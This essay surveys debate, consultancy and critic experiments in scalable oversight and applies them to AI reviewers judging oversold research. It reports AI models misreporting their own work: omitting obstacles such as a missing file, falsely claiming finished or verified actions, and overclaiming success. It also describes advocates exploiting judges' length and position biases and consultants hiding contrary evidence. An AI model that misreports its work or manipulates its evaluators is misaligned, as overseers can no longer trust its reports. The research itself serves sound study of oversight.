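# What persuasive-debater experiments show about AI judges of oversold research

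## Overselling, advocates and judges: the question and the terms

Overselling means presenting work as stronger, newer or more general than its evidence supports. Suppose a researcher's new method raises accuracy on two datasets. The researcher reports every number correctly but writes in the abstract that the method "solves" the task. An AI reviewer, a language model that reads a research paper and gives it comments and a score, should base its score on the results from the two datasets. However, the researcher benefits from a high score whether or not the method solves the task, and writing "solves" takes no extra work.

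Researchers in scalable oversight, a field of AI safety, have studied much the same situation under other names. Their practical problem is how a weaker evaluator can supervise a more capable system. In their experiments, an *advocate* is a person or model rewarded for getting a judge to accept a position, whether or not it is true. The *judge* is the person or model that decides which answer is right, or whether a piece of work is sound.

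### Overselling, fabrication and clear writing

An author who invents a third dataset is fabricating, and a reviewer who has only the paper will usually miss it because an invented table looks like a real one. Overselling leaves the real evidence on the page, so a careful reader can compare the word "solves" with the two rows of results and see that the claim goes too far. Omission fits neither description neatly. An author who leaves out a dataset on which the method failed may not have written a false sentence, but the reader has no result to compare with the claim.

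Clear writing can also raise a score, legitimately. An author who defines terms and puts the main result first makes the evidence easier to find without claiming more. To check whether a rewording changes a claim, a reader can ask what would have to be true for each version to hold. "Improves accuracy on both datasets we tried" needs two results, while "Solves the task" needs some reason to think that no important case remains. An author who replaces the first with the second has therefore changed the claim.

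AI systems also oversell their own work. In November 2026 OpenAI released two models, GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. Its system card, the safety report that accompanies a release, describes them as "more likely to omit known obstacles when reporting their work", in a passage quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. The French technology site Clubic reports in *GPT-6.2 arrive dans ChatGPT et Codex* that the card describes two tests in which the new models more often failed to mention an obstacle they had met during the work. In one example, the file that the model had to edit was missing. Extra instructions in Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, reduced the omissions.

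The trend has not been consistent. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), published two months earlier, compares how often models gave misleading final reports on coding tasks, such as false claims to have finished an action or verified a result. At maximum reasoning effort, the older GPT-5.6 Sol misrepresented its work four times as often as GPT-6 Astra. On a simpler test with a broken search tool, the older model failed to admit the limitation ten times as often. OpenAI chose the coding tasks to provoke dishonesty and ran both tests without its products' standard instructions, so the rates are weak evidence about everyday use. Still, when OpenAI simulated its own internal coding traffic, most of the misbehaviour it found was low-severity, and it gave "overstating confidence or overclaiming success" as examples of that kind.

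Under the distinction above, falsely reporting that a check was finished is fabrication, while failing to mention a missing file is overselling by omission. None of these tests involved a research paper, but a model reporting to its user is in much the same position as an author, because it did the work and also writes the account that someone else will use to grade that work.

### The debate game

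A reviewer's score for a paper can't be checked against a known right answer. If a reviewer scores the "solves" version of a paper above the "improves" version, that shows the wording changed the score, but not how well the reviewer separates sound papers from unsound ones. Debate experiments avoid this problem by using questions with known answers, so experimenters can tell whether a judge is following the truth or the rhetoric.

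The idea of using debate in this way comes from *AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018), which proposes it as a way to train AI systems on tasks too hard for a human to judge directly. In the proposed game, two agents see a question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a limit, and a human decides which agent gave the most true and useful information. One agent's win is the other's loss. The proposal rests on what Irving and colleagues call their central claim, that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, the best strategy for both agents is to tell the truth as convincingly as they can. Irving and colleagues write that whether it holds in any particular setting is an empirical question.

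"AI Safety via Debate" gives the example of a debate about where to go on holiday. Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali, which sounds warmer, so Bob is ahead. Alice replies that the passport won't arrive in time for Bali, which puts her ahead. Bob answers that an expedited passport takes two weeks. The judge's opinion changes with each statement, and a judge who stopped early would have felt sure and might have been wrong. The debate should end only when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind. It stays short because the agents follow a single line of argument instead of listing every fact about both places.

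The theoretical case is an analogy with computational complexity, the study of how hard problems are to solve and to check. Replace the human with a quick, limited procedure *H* that answers yes or no. Suppose that a single agent tries to get a yes to question *q*. The agent succeeds if

∃*x* *H*(*q*, *x*) = 1,

that is, if there is some argument *x* that the judge accepts. Add an opponent, and the condition becomes

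∃*x* ∀*y* *H*(*q*, *x*, *y*) = 1,

so that the argument must survive every possible reply *y*. More rounds add more alternating terms. In the language of the theory, a single agent lets the judge reach the problems in the class NP, whose solutions are easy to check once someone supplies them. A debate of sufficient length reaches PSPACE, a class believed to be much larger, which includes problems where the full reasoning is exponentially long.

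Counting prime numbers shows how a weak judge could manage this. Alice states how many primes there are below about a million, and how many of them are in the lower half of that range. If the total is false, the count for at least one half must be false too, and Bob points to that half. They repeat this with the half Bob chose, and after about twenty rounds they disagree only about whether a single number is prime. The judge only has to add, subtract and test that number.

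These results assume optimal play, and Irving and colleagues say they are only analogies. Go, another of their examples, suits the method because a novice can count the score at the end of a game between experts. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) acknowledges that few problems take the form of a two-player game with a winner.

The only experiment in the 2018 paper used MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The judge was an image classifier that saw only the few pixels the debating agents chose to reveal as they competed to convince it. Debate raised the classifier's accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9% with six pixels and from 48.2% to 85.2% with four. The result is encouraging but narrow, because the agents could choose misleading pixels but could not forge them, and they had no prose with which to oversell. Irving and colleagues treat honest evidence as a requirement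 of the method, remarking that it is no use debating how a coin landed if nobody ever reveals the coin. Unlike a fabricated paper, an oversold paper with true tables meets that requirement.

### With and without an opponent

In the experiments that followed, *debate* is any set-up in which a second advocate argues against the first before the judge decides. *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (Khan, Hughes and colleagues, 2024) describes a typical version. Two language models defend opposing answers to a question about a science-fiction story that they can read but the judge cannot. They write their arguments simultaneously in each of three rounds and can see each other's arguments from earlier rounds. The judge then picks an answer. A quotation tool marks a passage as verified only if it matches the story's text, which gives the judge the genuine evidence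 that the method needs.

In *consultancy*, the judge hears only one advocate and may question it. Michael and colleagues (2023) introduced consultancy in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* as a baseline for measuring what an opponent adds in debate. In the usual form, the experimenter assigns the advocate its answer, and half of the assigned answers are wrong. In *open consultancy*, the advocate defends its own answer, so how often the judge hears a false case depends on how often the advocate is mistaken.

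A *critic* is a second model that examines an answer and tells the judge what is wrong with it. In some set-ups the critic is also allowed to agree with the answer. This could matter a good deal when the work is sound, because a debate opponent would have to object anyway.

These roles carry over fairly directly to reviewing, with the author as the advocate and the AI reviewer as the judge. Reading a paper alone resembles consultancy, specifically open consultancy, because authors choose their own claims and often believe them. Zhang, Foster and Sedoc (2026), in *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof*, draw the same parallel for ordinary AI use, where a person deciding whether to accept one model's answer is in a consultancy. Reading a paper beside an independent critique resembles debate, but only loosely, because a paper makes many claims at once and a review ends in a graded score.

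In the opening example, the author writes "solves" and the critic replies that the evidence covers two datasets. The author might answer that these two include every standard case. The critic then names a standard case that neither contains. The reviewer can now reject the word "solves" by looking up one dataset, without having to judge the whole paper. Without the critic, a reviewer that doesn't think of the objection itself is like a judge who stops the holiday debate after the first statement.

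### Winning and being right

The experiments measure persuasiveness and judge accuracy separately. *Persuasiveness* is how often an advocate wins the judge's approval, whether or not the advocate is right. *Judge accuracy* is the share of the judge's decisions that match the known correct answer. A *false positive* is a wrong answer or unsound claim that the judge accepts.

For a consultant who defends the correct answer half the time, a little algebra connects the three. Let *a* be the share of correct answers that the judge accepts, and *b* the share of wrong answers that the judge accepts, which is the false-positive rate. Then

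persuasiveness = (*a* + *b*) / 2

judge accuracy = 1/2 + (*a* − *b*) / 2

A judge who accepts everything makes the advocate 100% persuasive and is right half the time. A perfect judge is always right, and the advocate persuades in only half the cases. Suppose an advocate learns to write better, and *a* rises from 70% to 90% while *b* rises from 30% to 50%. Persuasiveness rises from 50% to 70% and accuracy stays at 70%, but the judge now accepts half of all wrong answers instead of 30%. That is a serious loss for a reviewer whose job is partly to keep unsound work out, and it would not be visible from accuracy alone.

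Rejecting a true claim is also harmful. Zhang and colleagues ask that a review accept a false claim with at most some chosen probability, whatever strategy the advocate uses, and also accept a true claim reasonably often. Meeting one demand makes the other harder to meet, because each added check makes the review more likely to catch a false claim but also more likely to reject a true one by mistake.

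### What better advocates might do

More skilful advocacy could help the judge. True claims seem easier to defend because they have more real evidence behind them and that evidence is consistent, whereas someone defending a false claim has to work around the evidence that doesn't fit. On this view, added skill helps an advocate more when the claim is true than when it is false, so *a* rises faster than *b*. If this is correct, developers could train advocates only to win, with no answer key, and judges would become more accurate.

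The rival expectation is that skill helps whoever has it, because a capable writer can select favourable facts and sound confident about them when arguing for either answer. AI judges also have weaknesses unrelated to truth. Khan and colleagues found that their judges were strongly biased by an argument's position and length. To limit these biases, the researchers had to present each debate in both orders and cap the number of words. An author can exploit any such bias in a reviewer.

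Adding an opponent does not remove the worry entirely. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) describes the obfuscated argument, which is so tangled that an honest opponent can only guess which step is false. A judge who takes the lack of a refutation as proof would then accept a false claim. The paper also cites a suggestion that debate helps only judges with some minimum ability. A reviewer that cannot tell good objections from bad ones, for example, gains little from hearing both.

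The optimistic argument is also weaker for a paper read alone, because the central claim of Irving and colleagues compares lying with refuting a lie, and in consultancy nobody is there to refute it. An AI reviewer reading an oversold paper alone has to supply the refutation itself, from whatever evidence the author chose to print.

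## More persuasive advocates with and without an opponent: the 2024 reading experiments

Judges should become more accurate as advocates improve if added skill helps an advocate more when the claim is true, but not if it helps equally when the claim is false. Khan and colleagues tested this in 2024 by making language models more persuasive in steps and measuring judge accuracy at each step. Accuracy rose with persuasiveness when two advocates argued against each other, but fell when the judge heard only one.

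### Earlier experiments with human writers

Other researchers had already tried debate with human-written arguments on the same kind of question, and the first attempts failed. In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions*, Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues (2022) paid freelance writers to argue for a correct or an incorrect answer to a question about a long story, and to pick out one to three short passages in support. Judges then had 90 seconds with the story alone, with the story and the passages, or with the story, passages and arguments. The passages made judges more accurate, but adding the arguments did not, and judges did best with the story and passages only.

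The writers had not seen each other's arguments, so judges may have needed to read replies. *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) added a round of counter-arguments and gave judges up to five minutes. Under the simpler of two scoring rules, judges answered correctly 72.2% of the time with the arguments and counter-arguments, and 74.8% of the time with only the story and the passages. The difference was not statistically significant, but the arguments and counter-arguments showed no sign of helping.

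Michael and colleagues changed several things at once in *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*. They hid the story from the judge, drew most of their debaters from New York University's debate team, and let the judge ask questions and decide when to stop. Judges were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. Human consultants who defended a wrong answer deceived the judge 40% of the time.

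With GPT-4 as the advocate, accuracy was 78% in debate and 80% in consultancy, too close to tell apart. GPT-4 was unconvincing when it defended wrong answers. Judges were right 87% of the time in those cases, compared with 74% when it defended a correct answer. With the more skilled human advocates, accuracy was higher in debate and lower in consultancy than with GPT-4. This was an early hint of the opposite trends, but it rests on only two levels of skill, and student debaters also differ from GPT-4 in other ways.

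### The hidden story and the quotation tool

Khan and colleagues kept the hidden story and used language models as the advocates, which let them adjust the advocates' skill. Their questions come from QuALITY, a multiple-choice reading dataset. The stories are science fiction, mostly from the 1950s to the 1970s, with a median length of about 7,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). To be kept, a question had to be one that every annotator with unlimited time answered correctly and fewer than half of those with 45 seconds got right. The questions therefore have clear answers but are hard for someone in a hurry. The researchers also cut the four answers to two, the correct one and the wrong one annotators found most tempting.

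Debate and consultancy both ran for three rounds and at most 900 words. Each debater had up to 150 words per round and a consultant had up to 300, so that having two advocates didn't give the judge more to read. The AI judges saw two consultancies for every question, one arguing for the correct answer and one for the wrong answer.

The quotation tool labelled a quotation as unverified unless it matched the source exactly, ignoring punctuation and capital letters. This catches invented quotations but not genuine ones that fail to support the claim or whose meaning changes in the next sentence. An author who reports two real results and then writes that the method "solves" the problem would pass the same kind of check.

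The AI judge could always see which quotations were verified, but at first it gave these labels little weight. With the early prompts, its accuracy barely changed when the researchers relabelled one side's genuine quotations as unverified. After they wrote more explicit instructions, its accuracy was high when they relabelled the wrong debater's quotations and low when they relabelled the correct debater's, as it should be if the judge is using the labels.

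### Making advocates more persuasive, and measuring it

The experiments strengthened advocates mainly by best-of-N, in which the advocate writes N arguments for its answer (16, for example) and the one that a scoring model rates most convincing goes into the debate. The scoring model is GPT-4-Turbo, which, like the judge, has not seen the story. It reads each argument beside a dummy reply in which the opponent merely asserts that its own answer is right, then estimates how likely the advocate's answer is to be correct.

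In one example, two candidate arguments both said that a narrator distrusted a character called Ildwar Gorb. The scoring model gave one a probability of about 99.98% and the other about 95.4%. Best-of-N uses no answer key and, unlike training, does not change the advocate. The researchers also had another model criticise arguments so that the advocate could rewrite them, but the resulting advocates were less persuasive than those using best-of-N.

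To measure persuasiveness, suppose that advocate 1 defends answer *a*₁ and advocate 2 defends answer *a*₂ on each of *M* questions. Advocate 1's win rate is

*ω*₁ = (number of questions on which the judge picks *a*₁) / *M*.

Some answers are easier to defend than others, so the two advocates swap sides and the researchers average each advocate's win rates on the two sides. An advocate is more persuasive than its opponent if its average is above one half.

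Comparing many advocates calls for a common scale, and the researchers used Elo ratings, which come from chess. If the two advocates have ratings *E*₁ and *E*₂, the predicted win rate of advocate 1 is

1 / (1 + 10^((*E*₂ − *E*₁)/400)).

With a lead of 100 points, the exponent is −0.25. Ten to that power is about 0.56, and 1/(1 + 0.56) is about 0.64, so the stronger advocate should win about 64% of the time. The researchers chose the ratings that brought predicted win rates as close as possible to the observed ones. Only differences between ratings matter, so they set the rating of Claude 2.1 without any selection to zero. On that scale, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16 scored 141 and GPT-3.5-Turbo with best-of-16 scored −60, which implies that GPT-4-Turbo would win about 76% of their debates.

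A high rating could come from skill at defending the truth or skill at defending falsehoods. Each advocate therefore has two further ratings, *C* for when it defends the correct answer and *I* for when it defends the incorrect one. When two copies of the same advocate debate each other, the copy with the correct answer should win with probability

1 / (1 + 10^((*I* − *C*)/400)).

That is also the judge's expected accuracy. If *C* and *I* are equal, the accuracy is 50%, however persuasive the two copies are. If *C* is 200 points higher than *I*, it is about 76%. More persuasive debaters help the judge only if *C* rises faster than *I*.

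### The opposite trends

The researchers entered 20 advocates in a tournament, made from a few language models with different amounts of selection or criticism. Advocates were more persuasive when they argued for the correct answer, and this advantage was larger for those with higher overall ratings. Each advocate then debated a copy of itself on a separate set of 400 questions. GPT-4-Turbo, as the judge, was more accurate when the advocates had higher ratings. The same was true of Claude 2.1 and GPT-3.5-Turbo when they judged the same debates, though both were less accurate overall.

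In consultancy, a larger N also made advocates win more often. But consultants arguing for the wrong answer gained more than those arguing for the correct one, and the judge's accuracy fell.

With the most persuasive advocates, GPT-4-Turbo with best-of-16, judge accuracy was as follows.

| Judge | No advocate | Consultancy | Debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI (GPT-4-Turbo) | 48% | 54% | 76% |
| Human | 60% | 78% | 88% |

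An AI judge that could read the story scored 92.5%, so debate closed much of the gap and consultancy very little. People learned much more from a single consultant than the AI judge did. GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023, so we can't use its 54% to predict how well a current AI reviewer would do.

The human figures for debate and consultancy come from 21 judges who made 953 judgements on 47 questions. There is much less evidence that the trends hold for people, because the researchers tried only two weaker advocates on human judges. Accuracy in debate was lower with both, which fits the trend. But the two gave very similar results even though AI judges had rated them 139 points apart, so people and AI judges are apparently not persuaded by quite the same things.

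### Why wrong consultants gained more

Khan and colleagues' explanation is that training chat models on human feedback, which rewards honest and helpful answers, leaves them good at arguing for correct answers and bad at arguing for wrong ones. Best-of-N selection therefore has more room to improve arguments for wrong answers, and it can also find deceptive approaches that the model would seldom produce on its first try. Consistent with this account, advocates assigned a wrong answer often conceded, even when instructed not to. Best-of-N discards these concessions because they are unpersuasive.

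I doubt that this is the whole story, because selection faced the same imbalance in debate.

The scoring model's estimates varied much more across the wrong debater's sixteen arguments than across the correct debater's, so best-of-N selection had a lot of room to improve the wrong side's argument. Yet in debate, the correct side gained more. The presence of an opponent must therefore affect which side benefits, perhaps because the judge now reads the wrong side's best argument alongside the right side's best quotations.

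The judge's credulity explains part of the fall in accuracy under consultancy. Arnesen, Rein and Michael (2024), in *Training Language Models to Win Debates with Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy*, point out that the AI judge in the earlier study agreed with the strongest consultants over 90% of the time. When half the consultants are wrong, a judge that accepts 90% of answers can be at most 60% accurate, because even if it accepts every correct answer, it also accepts 80% of the wrong ones. Julian Michael makes the same criticism in a 2024 talk, *Empirical Progress on Debate*, and calls the judge "way too exploitable" by consultants.

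Arnesen and colleagues repeated the comparison with a judge they had adjusted to be less agreeable, using past human decisions. They also trained the advocates instead of selecting among their arguments. In debate, the judge's accuracy still rose, by 4 percentage points. In consultancy, it did not change by more than chance would explain. The decline Khan and colleagues found may therefore be specific to judges who believe most of what they hear. With the more sceptical judge, better consultants won more often without making the judge more accurate. That is still a poor result for anyone who hopes that well-argued papers will be easier to review correctly.

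In the same experiment, most of the benefit of debate came from having two cases to compare, which casts doubt on the idea that debate works through refutation. In one variant, the judge read a case for each answer side by side, written by advocates who had not seen each other's case. Accuracy was 75%, compared with 77% in debate and 68% with a single consultant. Khan and colleagues' results suggest the same, since their AI judges did best after only one or two rounds of debate, when the debaters had barely begun to answer each other.

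### Mistakes and confidence

Human judges chose the wrong answer in 22% of consultancies and 12% of debates. The researchers read the transcripts of all 161 mistakes and recorded one or more causes for each. In 74% of the mistaken consultancies, the judge failed to get the decisive evidence from a consultant defending the wrong answer. These consultants quoted real passages that seemed to support their answer and avoided the passages that would have disproved it. The judge could ask for contrary evidence, but if none appeared, the judge could not tell whether the consultant was hiding it or it did not exist. Much less often, in 14% of the mistakes, the judge went along with a consultant who offered no plausible evidence.

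Most mistakes in debate (67%) instead happened because the debater with the correct answer chose poor quotations, often when the story contained one that would have settled the matter. Better debaters should make fewer of these mistakes, whereas better consultants should be harder to catch. Michael and colleagues had found a similar difference with human advocates. One of that study's authors, who posts online as phone.spinning, adds that more careful judges could easily have avoided many of the errors in debates, but not the ones in consultancies. Together, that author and Julian Michael judged 36 of the human debates and got every one right.

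The typical consultancy mistake is more like a paper that leaves out the dataset on which the method failed than one that reports all its results but exaggerates them. In the second case, the reviewer already has the evidence that the consultant would have hidden. Other experiments deal with judges who can see the work.

Human judges' stated confidence was also closer to their actual accuracy in debate, and if anything they were underconfident. When the researchers kept only the debate judgements with at least 75% confidence, they retained 65% of the questions and accuracy rose to 94%. AI judges were overconfident in both formats. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its decision because the researchers had swapped the order of the answers. Its confidence was lower on average in these cases, but sometimes stayed above 98%.

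Asking the AI judge several times and taking a majority vote raised accuracy by 4 percentage points in debate but lowered it slightly in consultancy. Voting cancels out random mistakes, but it cannot help when the same argument misleads the judge every time. For the same reason, collecting several AI reviews of an oversold paper might help an editor less than expected.

### Rhetoric or better evidence

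An advocate can raise its win rate with anything that gets the judge's approval, whether more confident prose or a better quotation, and its Elo rating is the same either way. Khan, in *All of Akbir Khan's Comments + Replies*, worried that "persuasiveness" might be the wrong word, but thought it reasonable for an advocate that wins whichever answer it has to defend. His co-author Dan Valentine told a reader that the term simply meant a higher win rate, which leaves open what the winners were doing better.

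Much of the stronger debaters' advantage seems to have come from evidence. Within each family of models, they used more verified quotations and tended to choose longer ones, while weaker debaters more often repeated quotations or made them up. The choice of underlying model affected an advocate's rating more than selection did, and a more capable model presumably both understands the story better and writes better. So the more persuasive advocates were also better informed. The experiment never improved only the wording while holding the evidence fixed, which is the comparison that matters most for overselling.

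The AI judges favoured longer arguments even when those arguments were worse. The method was also circular, because Khan and colleagues used GPT-4-Turbo both to pick the best arguments and to judge the winner. phone.spinning raised this problem about a related study by the AI company Anthropic, asking what a rising Elo rating shows if the same judge does both jobs. When Khan and colleagues let a different model choose the arguments, the link between skill and accuracy became weaker. However, the rise under two other judges suggests that the selected arguments did not succeed only because of GPT-4-Turbo's quirks.

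The most useful test for the question of overselling compared advocates who could only quote, only argue, or do both. Without quotations, the AI judge became less accurate in both debate and consultancy, because an advocate with the wrong answer could lie more easily. The judge was much more accurate with quotations alone than with quotations and arguments together, so the added arguments mostly helped the side that was wrong.

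That agrees with the first experiment by Parrish and colleagues, in which human judges did best with selected passages and no arguments. If the same is true of papers, a reviewer might do better to assess the results before reading what the author says about them. Neither experiment tested this on papers, where readers usually need some explanation to understand a table.

### How far the result extends

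Khan and colleagues state that their findings depend on verified evidence. Without it, a debater could invent a story in which the wrong answer is correct, and the judge would have no way to detect this. They also note that their advocates had an advantage only in information, whereas future models may reason better than their judges. All the advocates had also been through training that encourages honesty. Khan called this a major limitation and said the team had tried a version of GPT-4 without such training, but it followed instructions too poorly to be usable.

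Debate did not help on other tasks. When the debaters and the judge were the same model with the same information, debate did worse than simpler ways of answering on nine of ten benchmarks. GPT-4 debaters also did not help a weaker judge, Claude 2, answer general-knowledge questions. Valentine considered these negative results weak evidence because the team had spent only a few weeks on them, but confirmed that QuALITY was the only dataset on which the team had tested the rise in accuracy with Elo. Valentine also expected human debaters who knew their judge was an AI to try strange strategies, and would not have been surprised if these broke the trend.

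The two authors, Khan and Valentine, differ slightly on how well best-of-N approximates the results of reinforcement learning, or training by reward. Khan called it a really good approximation. Valentine thought it approximated moderate amounts of such training, and that actual reinforcement learning could make advocates much more persuasive.

The study's own abstract slightly oversold its findings. A reader complained that it was somewhat overstated, and Valentine agreed to add caveats. The abstract in a listing of the conference version by Khan and colleagues introduces the main finding without naming the task. A later version begins the same sentence with "On the QuALITY comprehension task". The results are unchanged, but the added phrase limits the claim to what the researchers had tested.

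Later work supports the contrast between debate and consultancy more strongly than the idea that persuasion generally helps. *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims* (2025) found that AI judges of claims about COVID-19 and climate became more accurate when a consultant was right, and much less accurate when a consultant was confidently wrong. Their accuracy was more robust in debate. *Collaborative Disagreement Resolution for Scalable Oversight* (2026) tested a more cooperative set-up and found that best-of-N selection made little difference to accuracy, even though a second model took part.

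Experiments with assigned consultants may also understate how persuasive sincere authors are when they oversell a result. *AI Debaters are More Persuasive when Arguing in Alignment with Their Own Beliefs* (2025) reports that language models persuade judges more often when they defend what they already believe, in consultancy as well as in debate. In the reading experiments, consultants who defended a wrong answer usually had reason to reject it, but an author who oversells a result may well believe the claims.

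## One-sided defence and independent criticism when the judge can see the work

A reviewer has the whole paper, unlike the judges in the reading experiments. Researchers have also compared debate and consultancy on tasks where the judge reads the full problem and the proposed answer, and its only disadvantage is being a weaker model than the advocates. In the early experiments of this kind, debate helped much less than it had in the reading experiments. More recent experiments found that one independent critic can help a good deal, though not every judge benefits.

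### Judges with the same material as the debaters

In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) set nine question-answering tasks, with Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 as the advocate and four models of differing strength as judges. In three tasks they hid an article from the judge, much as Khan and colleagues had hidden the story. They hid nothing in the other six tasks, which covered mathematics, logic, science and general knowledge. One of these six included images.

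On the tasks with a hidden article, debate beat both consultancy and the judge's unaided guess, except with the weakest judge. On the other tasks, debate still beat consultancy, but consultancy is easy to beat when half the consultants have to defend a wrong answer. Debate had almost no advantage over a judge answering alone. On the text tasks with no hidden article, one judge (GPT-3.5) did better after a debate, one showed no reliable difference, and two did worse. One of those two was Gemini Pro 1.5 itself, which had little to learn from debaters of its own ability. Stronger debaters also raised accuracy less than they had in the reading experiments.

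In Kenton and colleagues' open consultancy experiments, the consultant's own answer was right 84% of the time on the text tasks with no hidden article. The judge found the consultant about equally convincing whether it was right or wrong. The judge was also worse at catching the consultant's own errors than at catching wrong answers that the experimenters had assigned. Kenton and colleagues suspect this is because the questions a strong model gets wrong are harder than average. A sincere author's mistakes are likely to be of the same kind, which is discouraging for reviewers.

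Adding an opponent made the judge much better at noticing a wrong choice and a little worse at accepting a right one. The opponent in this version had to disagree even when the first advocate was correct. Kenton and colleagues suggested letting both debaters choose freely, so they could end up on the same side.

### An author, a critic free to agree, and a judge

Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, tested a set-up of this kind. One model, the author, writes a solution to a problem. A critic reads it and says whether it agrees and why. The two then exchange further speeches, and a weaker model judges whether the solution is correct. The critic gains nothing by objecting for its own sake, because it loses if it disagrees with a solution that the judge finds correct.

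The comparison condition was open consultancy, with the same author and solution but no critic. Two shorter versions separated the effects. In one, the judge saw only the solution. In the other, the judge also saw the critic's first message, but no further speeches.

The problems had answers that a computer could check. For code, the researchers used 976 programming-contest problems from the CodeContests+ dataset, with hidden tests to check whether each program was correct. For logic, they used the 120 evaluation puzzles of ARC-AGI-2, in which a solver must infer a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids and produce a new grid exactly. They tested five pairings of a stronger author and critic with a weaker judge, each drawn from a single family of models. In one pairing, Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 62.5% of the puzzles alone and its judge, Gemini 3 Flash, solved 12.5%.

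### Macro-F1

Most of the authors' solutions were correct, so a judge could score well on accuracy by accepting everything. Elasky and colleagues therefore used macro-F1, which gives equal weight to how well the judge handles correct solutions and how well it handles wrong ones. Let *A* be the number of correct solutions the judge accepts, *R* the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and *E* its total number of errors of both kinds. Then

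F1 for correct solutions = 2*A* / (2*A* + *E*)

F1 for wrong solutions = 2*R* / (2*R* + *E*)

and macro-F1 is the average of the two.

Suppose that 70 of 100 solutions are correct. A judge that accepts all of them makes 30 errors and has an accuracy of 70%. Its F1 is 0.82 for correct solutions and zero for wrong ones, so its macro-F1 is 0.41. A second judge accepts 55 of the correct solutions and rejects 15 of the wrong ones. It also makes 30 errors, but its macro-F1 is 0.64. Both judges have the same accuracy, even though only the second rejects any unsound work.

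*When does debate help a weak judge* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) is the team's online account of the work, rewritten in June. In the comments, a reader who had worked on earlier debate experiments pointed out that the measure, macro-F1, rewards a balance between accepting and rejecting answers. A judge who guesses at random scores better by accepting half of the answers than by accepting 90%. If consultancy makes judges accept more answers, debate might score better even when neither judge can tell right answers from wrong ones.

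The team's reply is convincing. For the strongest pairing on code, they calculated what a random guesser would score if it accepted as many solutions as the real judge did. The guesser would score 0.498 for debate and 0.487 for consultancy, a difference of about one point, compared with the observed gain of 14. Plain accuracy also rose, by 7.6 points for that pairing and by almost 11 points for each of the two logic pairings. Balanced accuracy, which averages the judge's accuracy on correct and on wrong solutions, rose by 13 to 14 points for all three pairings. A judge can't raise this measure merely by accepting fewer answers.

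### What defence and criticism changed

Macro-F1 was higher with debate than with consultancy on three of the five pairings. The gains were 14.0 points for Gemini and 15.7 for Claude Opus on the puzzles, and between 7.3 and 14.0 for the larger Qwen models on code, depending on the judge's instructions. On the other two pairings, both on code, the differences were +1.4 points for OpenAI's gpt-oss models and −0.2 for the smaller Qwen models, neither distinguishable from zero. With this amount of data, the researchers could have missed a gain of three to five points.

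The breakdown of errors is more informative. The first number in each table cell is the percentage of all verdicts in which the judge accepted a wrong solution (a false positive), and the second is the percentage in which it rejected a correct one.

| Author and critic / judge | Solution only | With author's defence | With critic's first message | Full debate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro / 3 Flash, logic | 13.3 / 10.8 | 18.3 / 0.8 | 9.2 / 0.0 | 8.3 / 0.0 |
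| Opus 4.6 / 4.5, logic | 16.0 / 21.0 | 27.7 / 2.5 | 19.2 / 0.8 | 18.5 / 0.8 |
| Qwen3.5-122B / 35B, code | 17.0 / 4.7 | 16.0 / 3.5 | 7.9 / 3.4 | 8.7 / 3.4 |
| gpt-oss-120B / 20B, code | 13.0 / 3.7 | 13.5 / 4.6 | 14.9 / 3.2 | 13.5 / 3.4 |
| Qwen3.5-35B / Qwen3-4B, code | 11.3 / 13.8 | 13.3 / 10.3 | 11.1 / 11.4 | 14.9 / 7.5 |

In the first three rows, false positives were 7.3 to 10.0 percentage points lower with debate than with consultancy. These figures are shares of all verdicts, so they understate how much less often judges accepted wrong programs. Only about 26% of the larger Qwen author's programs were wrong, and its judge accepted roughly three in five of those after hearing the author's defence and one in three after a debate.

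Elasky and colleagues write that consultancy made judges agree with the author more often, whether or not the author was right. On the puzzles, for example, once the author had explained its grid, the Opus judge almost stopped rejecting correct grids but accepted many more wrong ones. The explanation gave the judge a rule to check the grid against, which helped when the rule was right but misled the judge otherwise. The defence still reduced errors overall, because wrong rejections fell by more than wrong acceptances rose. For the two larger pairings on code, the defence changed very little in either direction.

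The June account adds mathematics, where reading the author's defence as well as the solution lowered the judge's macro-F1 in all three pairings: from 0.64 to 0.54 for the larger Qwen models, from 0.75 to 0.68 for gpt-oss, and from 0.63 to 0.54 for the smaller Qwen models. Debate scored better than consultancy in two of the three, which makes five of eight pairings overall. For gpt-oss, though, the judge did just as well with the solution alone as with debate. The scores deserve some caution, because the team had earlier left mathematics out on the grounds that an author can reach the right final number by bad reasoning.

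A paper's results are something like the bare solution, and its abstract and discussion are like the defence. The comparison is loose, because the defenders here argued that an answer was correct, not that a correct result was important or general. Still, whether a defence helped depended a good deal on the task, and where it helped, it also made judges more likely to accept wrong work.

In the Opus row, the judge made more false positives with a critic than with the solution alone, which also qualifies the case for critics. The critic was free to agree, and it endorsed about half of the wrong grids, so in those rounds the judge had two models supporting a wrong answer. When the researchers had a model review a sample of transcripts, at least 85% of the errors that critics missed involved accepting the author's framing and checking the work within it. In the same way, a critic who accepts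 an oversold paper's own standard for solving the task may check every number and find nothing wrong.

### When criticism is useful

Elasky and colleagues explain the split between the pairings by two conditions that must both hold for criticism to help the judge. The critic has to be better at telling correct solutions from wrong ones than the judge is when it reads the solution alone. The judge also has to check what the critic says, because it gains little if it only summarises the criticism and weighs it against the author's statement.

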